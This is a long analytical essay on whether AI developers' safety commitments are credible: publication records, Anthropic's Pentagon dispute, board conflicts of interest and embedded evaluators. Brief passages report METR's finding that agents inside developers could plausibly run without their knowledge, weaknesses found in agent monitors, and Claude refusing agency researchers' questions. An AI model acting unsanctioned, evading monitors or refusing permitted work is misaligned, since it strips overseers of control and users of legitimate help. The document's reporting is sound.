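Strauss and colleagues counted the generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Weighted by each institution's share of authorship, these made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. By this measure, the companies were somewhat more interested in safety than the universities were.

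The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and wrote little about what happens once people use a product. Only 4 per cent of their papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright or factual errors, compared with 6 per cent for the universities. Six of the companies' papers concerned behaviour such as flattering or persuading users, and none of those examined addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Four of the company and university papers combined dealt with moderation and filtering, although developers rely on both every day.

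These gaps fit what a company would do if it avoided findings that could hurt sales. But Strauss and colleagues also attribute them to the many researchers at these companies who worry most about catastrophes from very capable models. A company that sincerely had that worry would also study alignment first. The count is rough because it relied on keywords in titles and abstracts to find the neglected topics, and it excluded system cards, where developers report some of their tests for persuasion and similar risks. The 4 per cent figure therefore understates what the companies disclose, though probably not by enough to change the pattern.

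Safety was also a much less common subject when these companies started publishing on it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 34 of the papers accepted by a set of academic venues in 2020, or 0.5 per cent, were about AI safety. By 2025 the number had risen to 1,282, or 6.4 per cent. These figures cover the whole field, not just developers, but they suggest that writing a safety paper took more independence of mind in 2020 than it does now, when it is a normal way to build a career. Research on racial harm did not grow in the same way. The four machine learning venues that publish most of the safety work had 3,307 papers on safety and ethics, of which 30 were about race.

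Developers' own writing suggests similar priorities. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications, and found that safety and risk dominated both while ethics was marginal. In the articles for the public, OpenAI tended to group many different concerns under "AI safety". This broad usage matters when interpreting the company's claim that a fifth of its compute goes to safety, though using the word is not itself a costly signal.

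### Findings that stay inside

Withheld findings are hard to document because a company that withholds them successfully leaves no trace. Strauss and colleagues found that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite journalists' reports that DeepMind might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. But DeepMind was also changing from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models, and busy product teams write fewer papers. Neither explanation shows that the company suppressed a safety result.

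Delayed disclosure is easier to establish. Anthropic began checking its training environments for faults in April 2026 but did not publish its findings until the end of August. Other developers could have made the same mistakes in those months, so an earlier warning might have done more for safety than many papers. Anthropic may have warned them privately, and publishing immediately would have meant admitting a fault before it was fully repaired. Still, a company harms itself much less by disclosing a problem it has already solved.

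### What is hard to fake

Outside replication is the most obvious test of a company's research, and it is rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the published alignment papers it examined. Those papers came from across the field, so academics share the blame. But outsiders face an added obstacle in replicating developers' research, because only the developers have the records of how people use their products and how the models respond.

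Strauss and colleagues want developers of high-risk systems to open those records in stages. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. The proposal would also protect participating companies from some lawsuits. This would make disclosure less risky, and therefore weaker evidence of a company's intentions, but the public would learn much more about the models. That is a good trade, since people want to know what a company intends mainly because they can't see what its products do.

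A developer can also commit to publishing a study before it knows the result, which makes a good result stronger evidence that the developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of a good result in any one study of its model, and a careless developer has a 30 per cent chance. If each must publish a single study whatever the result, a good result is about 2.7 times as likely to come from the careful developer. If each instead runs five independent studies and publishes only the best, the careless developer will have a good result to publish 83 per cent of the time, and the careful one almost always, so a good result is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the careful developer. An outsider who began with even odds that a developer was careful would, after seeing a good result, be 73 per cent sure in the first case and 55 per cent sure in the second.

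Anthropic's schedule for its Risk Reports requires the company to publish something even when the results are bad, but the company still chooses most of the tests. A developer could go further by registering its tests, and the results that would count as failure, with an outside body before training ends.

Neither safeguard helps if a company avoids awkward questions, so the choice of subject matters as much as the method. Developers have the records to study how many people become dependent on their chatbots and whether features that prolong conversations make that dependence worse. A company that published the answer before a court demanded it, and then removed a popular feature because of it, would lose customers to competitors that had not done the research.

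## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

Anthropic faced more visible consequences in February 2026, when it refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

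### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The figure was the most the contract could pay. The company relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

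In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained both exceptions. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He did not object to military work in general, and Claude already helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

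In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The Pentagon threatened to drop the company, designate it a supply chain risk, or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply it. Amodei refused on 26 February. O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic was still willing to negotiate.

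On 27 February Hegseth also told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Those contractors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres Anthropic depends on. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it changed suppliers.

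### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin threw out one designation on 27 August, along with Trump's order to the agencies. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the government's whole justification for its three actions was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote it after two of the actions had been taken, and he assumed that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, a claim the government later dropped.

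The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 procurement law concerns a supplier's conduct, not its motives. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could change how the model behaves. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive conduct, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

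Anthropic therefore remains excluded from Pentagon work. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

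The courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court thought it was responding to the rejected contract term. If Lin is right, Anthropic could perhaps have refused quietly and lost only the contract. Much of the harm to the company would then have come from the publicity, which also brought it admirers.

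### The government's argument

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon holds that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how. This argument is serious because Congress decides what the armed forces may do, and Amodei is not an elected official. Amodei conceded that some of the surveillance he feared may currently be legal, so the government can fairly reply that Congress should change the law.

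The government also worries that a model that stops cooperating during an operation could get people killed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later fixed such refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Michael's memo also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

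Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a broader complaint Michael made on CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much of what the Pentagon's suppliers do. Amodei had described only two narrow exceptions, so either he or Michael was giving a misleading account of the terms.

All this is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a security threat. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had called that the department's prerogative. Days before the designation, however, Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology, and the government later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin thought neither was consistent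 with a real fear of sabotage.

The penalty may also affect what other developers do. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that companies can't keep safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may bring a designation. Fewer companies would then refuse, but another refusal would be stronger evidence of commitment because the company would know the penalty in advance.

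### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the penalties. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said several other leading developers generally shared these red lines, without naming any. Press reports that month said xAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes.

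OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes", but adds limits. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to relax this limit. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. But the published extract gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and none for the policy that requires human control.

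OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. On 2 March it added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with data bought from companies, the example Amodei had given. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

OpenAI said it could enforce its limits better than Anthropic could under Anthropic's original contract. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff. It may be right, because a supplier can do little to enforce a prohibition if it cannot see what happens on a classified network. But its claim that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons is too strong, since a model in a data centre can send instructions to a connected weapon. *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* also objected that the public had no proof of what the company had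 secured.

The deal is weak evidence for or against OpenAI's commitment to safety. A careful company might have signed it because the technical controls looked sound, but a company with no interest in safety would also have signed it for the business. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer other developers the same terms, which was decent, but OpenAI gave up little by doing so.

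### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Financial Express puts revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.56 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion of the half-year total for the first quarter. At the first-quarter rate, the contract was worth about four days' sales. A million extra subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in the same amount in ten months.

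The effect on other customers could be much larger. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports a warning that the company gave while asking a court for urgent relief, so it had reason to put the figure high. Anthropic was more guarded with investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the warning in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses". Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned there that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

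The figures in the table below are mostly guesses, because the two customer figures and the legal fees are not public. They cover April to September 2026, except for the lost federal contracts, which are counted in full.

| | Best case for Anthropic | Worst case for Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost federal contracts | $100 million | $400 million | Half the Pentagon's ceiling, or all of it and as much again from other agencies |
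| Lost contractors and companies | $285 million | $2,850 million | 1 or 10 per cent of reported sales |
| Legal fees | $20 million | $50 million | Two lawsuits |
| Sales to new subscribers | $600 million | $120 million | Five million or one million people at $20 a month |
| Net result | Gain of $195 million | Loss of $3,180 million | |

So even the direction of the result is uncertain. The table leaves out recruitment, where the refusal probably attracted people who dislike military work or this administration and put off some others. It also leaves out the Commerce Department's export restrictions of June, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The government attributed these to a concern that the models could bypass their security restrictions, and lifted the export restrictions within weeks (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic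 were unlawful, judge rules*). If hostility left over from February also contributed, the refusal cost more than the table shows.

Anthropic's growth after the refusal does not show that refusing was good business. Claude's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within days, and the company's revenue rose by about 144 per cent from the first quarter to the second. But Anthropic was already growing very fast. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the $4.6 billion it earned in all of 2025, and nearly two thirds of that quarter had passed before the refusal. It also released better models during those months, and much of its revenue comes from programmers and businesses, who are less likely than private subscribers to choose a supplier out of sympathy.

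Growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz says that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI, which he attributes mainly to the quality of its models. If buyers had mostly been rewarding the refusal, OpenAI should have suffered for signing. Outsiders would need sign-ups by date and type of customer to separate the effect of the refusal from that of model quality, and Anthropic has not published them.

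Anthropic's expectations on 26 February matter more than what happened later. The company knew that the Pentagon might designate it, and could not know that the letter would be narrow or that a judge would step in. If it saw a 5 per cent chance of losing half of a year's sales, which were $35 billion in the year to September, its expected loss was $875 million, more than four times the value of the contract. It could have sought a compromise like OpenAI's, though nobody knows whether Hegseth would have offered it one. A company that cared only about profit would probably have tried harder to reach one, so the refusal comes closer to meeting the separating condition than one would judge from its small direct cost.

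### The principle and the danger

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will take risks for some principles. It is much weaker evidence of the company's commitment to preventing catastrophic risk from AI, because Amodei's objections were about civil liberties and weapons that don't yet work well enough. A company could maintain both objections and still train a model that escapes its control or helps someone make a biological weapon. The issues are partly connected, since AI that helps a government watch everyone could concentrate power dangerously, and an unreliable model with weapons is a small version of the problem of losing control of AI. But Anthropic did not have to slow its research or withhold a model to refuse.

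Critics noticed that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment that same week, on the day Hegseth met Amodei. The change had been under discussion for a year, so the dispute can't have caused it. Still, of the two commitments, Anthropic kept the cheaper one. In the table's worst case, keeping it lost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in profit over six months, if half of each dollar of revenue is profit. A pause of the same length would have lost it about $8.6 billion on the earlier estimate.

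Anthropic's reasons for the two decisions are also hard to reconcile. It dropped the pause commitment because competitors would have carried on without it, yet it refused the Pentagon's terms although OpenAI was ready to take its place within hours. Anthropic could answer that it was refusing to take part in something wrong, whereas a pause is only worthwhile if it makes the world safer. That position is coherent, but it means outsiders can't infer from the refusal that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model if its competitors kept going.

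## Directors, advisers and evaluators with ties to competing developers

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced public court opinions, but most safety decisions leave no such record, so outsiders depend on the directors, advisers and evaluators who watch companies make them. Few people understand this work well, and many of those who judge one developer have a financial stake in another, work for it or with it, or have a spouse who works there.

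### Reid Hoffman leaves OpenAI's board

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, backed OpenAI from its founding in 2015 and later joined its board, where he owed loyalty to OpenAI's charitable mission. He also sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing its own chatbot.

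Reid Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023. He explained that Greylock was funding companies such as Tome, which paid for OpenAI's tools, and that by leaving he could settle any future conflict in advance (Malay Mail, 2023). He also said that OpenAI and its board had always monitored his involvement for conflicts (Gulf News, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*).

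Reid Hoffman's departure from OpenAI's board looked voluntary until November 2023, when Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman had asked him to leave and had insisted. Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection.

Altman's request was reasonable even if he had other motives. A director who hears OpenAI's plans for its next model can't forget them when he advises a competitor, and he could hardly leave the room whenever the board discussed competition. But if Altman forced Hoffman to resign, the resignation is weak evidence of Hoffman's scruples. OpenAI also applied the standard unevenly. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat while his company, Quora, ran Poe, an app that sold access to chatbots from both OpenAI and Anthropic. D'Angelo could have called Quora a customer of OpenAI, but some of Greylock's companies were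 customers too.

Altman may have come to regret the request, since Hoffman supported him publicly after the dismissal. Hoffman's vote alone would not have saved Altman, because the four directors who dismissed him would still have been a majority on a board of seven, but Hoffman might have persuaded one of them not to do it.

### The law on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law of 1914, forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations. The government doesn't have to prove that the arrangement caused harm, and the usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the boards. The rule applies to both public and private corporations if each is large enough, which in 2023 meant having more than about $45 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits. Fortune (2023) wrongly wrote that it covers only publicly traded corporations,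 and on that basis excluded start-ups such as OpenAI and Inflection.

The exemptions matter more for AI. They depend on competitive sales, meaning what a company earned in its last financial year from products that compete with the other company's. In 2023 the law allowed a shared director if any one of these conditions held:

- Either company's competitive sales were below about $4.5 million.
- Either company's competitive sales were below 2 per cent of its total sales.
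- Each company's competitive sales were below 4 per cent of its total sales.

The law would have let Hoffman stay at OpenAI, because Inflection had no competitive sales when he left. It released its chatbot, Pi, only in May 2023. Microsoft's sales were about $198 billion in the year to June 2022, so it could have earned almost $4 billion from products that competed with OpenAI's and still qualified for an exemption. These tests suit industries in which competitors already sell the same thing, but two AI developers may be racing to build something that neither has sold yet. A director who knows both research plans could do the most damage at that stage.

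The statute names directors and officers but not advisers, spouses or outside evaluators, and it is unclear whether it covers board observers. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk claimed that Hoffman and an observer from Microsoft had violated the statute. The federal antitrust agencies told the court in January 2025 that a resignation does not automatically end such a claim, and that having an observer on a board can raise the same concern about shared information.

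Congress wrote the rule to protect competition, not honest judgement about safety. Someone who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic might help them agree to slow down together. Advocates of pacing would welcome that, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

Recusal failed in a similar case outside AI. Fortune reports that Eric Schmidt sat on Apple's board while running Google. He stepped out of discussions about the iPhone, but Google kept entering Apple's markets, and he resigned in 2009 because he would have had to miss more and more of the meetings.

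### Microsoft's observer seat

After Altman returned in November 2023, Microsoft obtained a seat on OpenAI's board for an observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Microsoft had pushed for the seat after Altman's dismissal. This was understandable, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had almost no warning of the dismissal. But OpenAI's directors had to put the charity's mission first, while Microsoft's observer worked for an investor that was also building competing products.

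Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. In its letter to OpenAI, it mentioned "significant progress" since the crisis and confidence in the company's direction. Chan (2024), in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*, placed the decision in the context of regulators' interest in the partnership. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, reported that Apple dropped its plan for a board role at the same time. Two such different companies are unlikely to have withdrawn in the same week by coincidence, so pressure from regulators is a better explanation than OpenAI's progress.

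Three weeks after leaving OpenAI's boardroom, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, so its departure removed a real conflict of interest. But Microsoft kept its contracts and its claim on OpenAI's profits, and OpenAI planned regular meetings with its main partners and investors. Microsoft gave up so little by leaving that a company unconcerned about conflicts of interest would have made the same choice.

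### Holden Karnofsky's family tie

The law on shared directors does not cover family ties, although married couples usually share money and often confide in each other. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder then led by Holden Karnofsky, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and the researcher Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

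This disclosure was unusually full, and critics drew most of their material from it. Karnofsky had helped to direct a large grant to OpenAI, which employed his housemates and future brother-in-law. He could reply that he knew these people because they shared his worries about AI, and that he told readers about the connection immediately. Both points are fair, but readers still had to decide how far to discount his judgement that OpenAI deserved the money.

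After Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018, her husband, Karnofsky, was helping to supervise a company where she was a manager. She and Dario left to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. If he was still a director for any part of that year, he was helping to govern a company that his wife was preparing to compete with. Recusals could not have resolved this conflict, so he was right to leave. Shivon Zilis, who has children with Musk, had a similar tie and left the same board in March 2023, the month Musk incorporated xAI.

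*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, recommended the type of promise on which Anthropic had built its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, he again disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president, and said that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Critics have worried more about the influence of his circle than about his honesty. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the article pointed to Open Philanthropy's links with OpenAI and Anthropic, and feared that the resulting rules would suit the leading companies. Open Philanthropy rejected the suggestion.

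Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025 and led the policy rewrite that removed its pause commitment. He no longer owed loyalty to a competitor, so his conflict was now between the company's interests and those of the public the policy was meant to protect. On the earlier estimates, a year-long pause would have cost Anthropic about $17 billion in profit, and the average founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing price. His wife has pledged to give away most of her stake, but the rest would still be worth a fortune.

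Nearly anyone senior enough to lead the rewrite would have owned Anthropic shares, so replacing Karnofsky with a colleague would have reduced the conflict without removing it. Anthropic could have handled the conflict better by publishing an outside assessment of the draft before the board voted. Although readers can judge his argument that protection against state-backed hackers was years away, they can't tell how hard the company looked for a slower plan that would have kept some of the promise.

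### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks, senior author on the study of safety benchmarks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advises the public about the dangers of AI. He has also advised xAI since its launch in 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no shares. In 2024 the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

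That July the start-up Gray Swan AI launched with products for testing AI models and protecting them from misuse. Hendrycks had co-founded it and owned shares. Pirate Wires, an online publication, accused him of promoting a law that would bring his own company customers. The publication's founder, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he had an interest in opposing the law.

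The accusation accurately described Hendrycks's situation. An audit requirement would probably have increased demand for testing software even if Gray Swan never audited anyone. That doesn't establish that he supported the bill for that reason, and he had been warning about catastrophic risks for years before he had anything to sell.

Hendrycks gave up his shares within days and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. He said he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. The divestment is good evidence against the accusation, because someone who backed the bill to enrich himself would have kept the shares and perhaps withdrawn from the campaign. However, outsiders did not know what the shares of such a young company were worth, and Hendrycks acted only after the story appeared, when his stake had become a danger to the bill. Governor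 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Hendrycks remained an adviser to xAI after he divested. The bill would have applied to xAI too, and Musk endorsed it, so this tie gave Hendrycks no obvious reason to favour the bill. The tie matters more when he vouches for the company. In July 2025, researchers at other developers complained that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without publishing safety tests. Hendrycks answered that xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results, so readers had only his word. The dollar a year he is paid is too little to buy his loyalty, but he may lose his access to the company, and whatever influence he has there, if he attacks it in public.

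### Paul Christiano's three roles

Christiano led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In September 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board.

The same month, ARC announced that its evaluation team would become a separate organisation, and in December the team took the name METR. For about three months, until the separation, Christiano was a trustee with power over Anthropic's board while he ran the organisation that housed a leading evaluator of its models. He had no financial interest in Anthropic, as the Trust's rules required, but he had reason to want both institutions to look successful.

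He left the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. That August the institute signed agreements to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A little over three years after leaving OpenAI, he had overseen evaluators, helped to supervise Anthropic and joined the government body that would test both companies' models. His duties changed with each post, and he resolved each conflict of interest by resigning.

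If Christiano had waited a year between leaving the Trust and joining the government, he would have looked more independent, but he would have missed the year in which the institute was hiring its first staff and negotiating its first access to models. Before his appointment, the press reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected to it, mainly because of his views and his links to the effective altruism movement rather than his place on the Trust.

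### How evaluators depend on developers

METR tries to keep AI companies' money out of its work. Its funding comes from donations, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organisation accepts no compensation for risk assessments. METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. On its website, it commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing, in each assessment, any that remain.

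That last rule will matter more if Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away about $113 billion. AI safety charities are obvious candidates for the money, and a charity that expected some of it would have a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise. But the rule does not mention investors or former employees. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round.

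METR also depends on developers for free computing and access to models. They give it large amounts of computing on their models, which it uses for research as well as evaluations, and they decide whether it can see an unreleased model. Of the 22 assessments METR lists, 19 involved the developer, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had piloted informal evaluations but had no formal arrangements with commitments on access. Any company could have stopped cooperating without legal consequences.

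Evaluators also have to employ people who could work for developers, because developers' arguments for a model's safety now depend on details of how they trained it. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR must compete directly with developers for talent. An employee who hopes to be hired by a developer has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if METR pays her well.

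METR has been unusually frank about the effects of its ties to developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. It concludes that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. The report also explains that METR's need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the project. Companies could leave without anyone announcing it, and METR challenged relatively few of their redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

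The last of these choices probably hurt readers the most. A customer or regulator needs a comparison to know which developer is more careful, and METR is one of very few organisations that has had inside access to several. METR stands by its conclusions, and its admission is a reason to trust METR, since nobody could have forced it to publish one.

METR has criticised developers on serious points despite depending on them. In May 2026, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems with which Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents. Because METR needs both companies' cooperation, these criticisms are more credible, while its praise and its silence about differences between companies deserve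 more caution.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised to match this, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have editorial independence.

However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The talks covered having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. Anthropic said this did not fairly describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators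 it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

Anthropic's talks had begun to change by 8 October, before the report came out, and a week later the company announced terms close to what it had promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of Altman's promise.

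| Evaluator | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a limited review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Findings only with Anthropic's approval |
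| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo agreed not to publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no document survives, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

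Engineers may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Both had worked for evaluators before, Balesni at Apollo and Korbak at the British government's AI Security Institute, so they had useful contacts there but also loyalties that an employer might distrust. Whichever account is right, employees who read about the case will probably be warier of answering evaluators' questions. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees believed they were private.

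Both companies chose their own evaluators. An insincere company would choose a weak or friendly one, so it counts in Anthropic's favour that it gave the fullest access to METR, which had publicly faulted its reasoning five months earlier. The arrangement also carried some risk for Anthropic, because METR published two more reviews in the month before the company listed its shares. But no law stops either company from replacing an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

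Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to defend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should embed with a developer while doing other significant business with it.

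Accenture sells about $70 billion of services a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small evaluator. It has a larger interest in Claude's reputation, because a damaging report would make its consultants' work harder to sell.

METR is more like a shared director, because it has agreements with two competitors and learns both companies' secrets. The Clayton Act does not apply to evaluators, and a strict ban on sharing them would be a mistake, because an evaluator who has seen both companies can tell whether one is unusually careless. Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August 2026, though it believes attackers obtained no sensitive information.

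### The White House Accord's outside auditor

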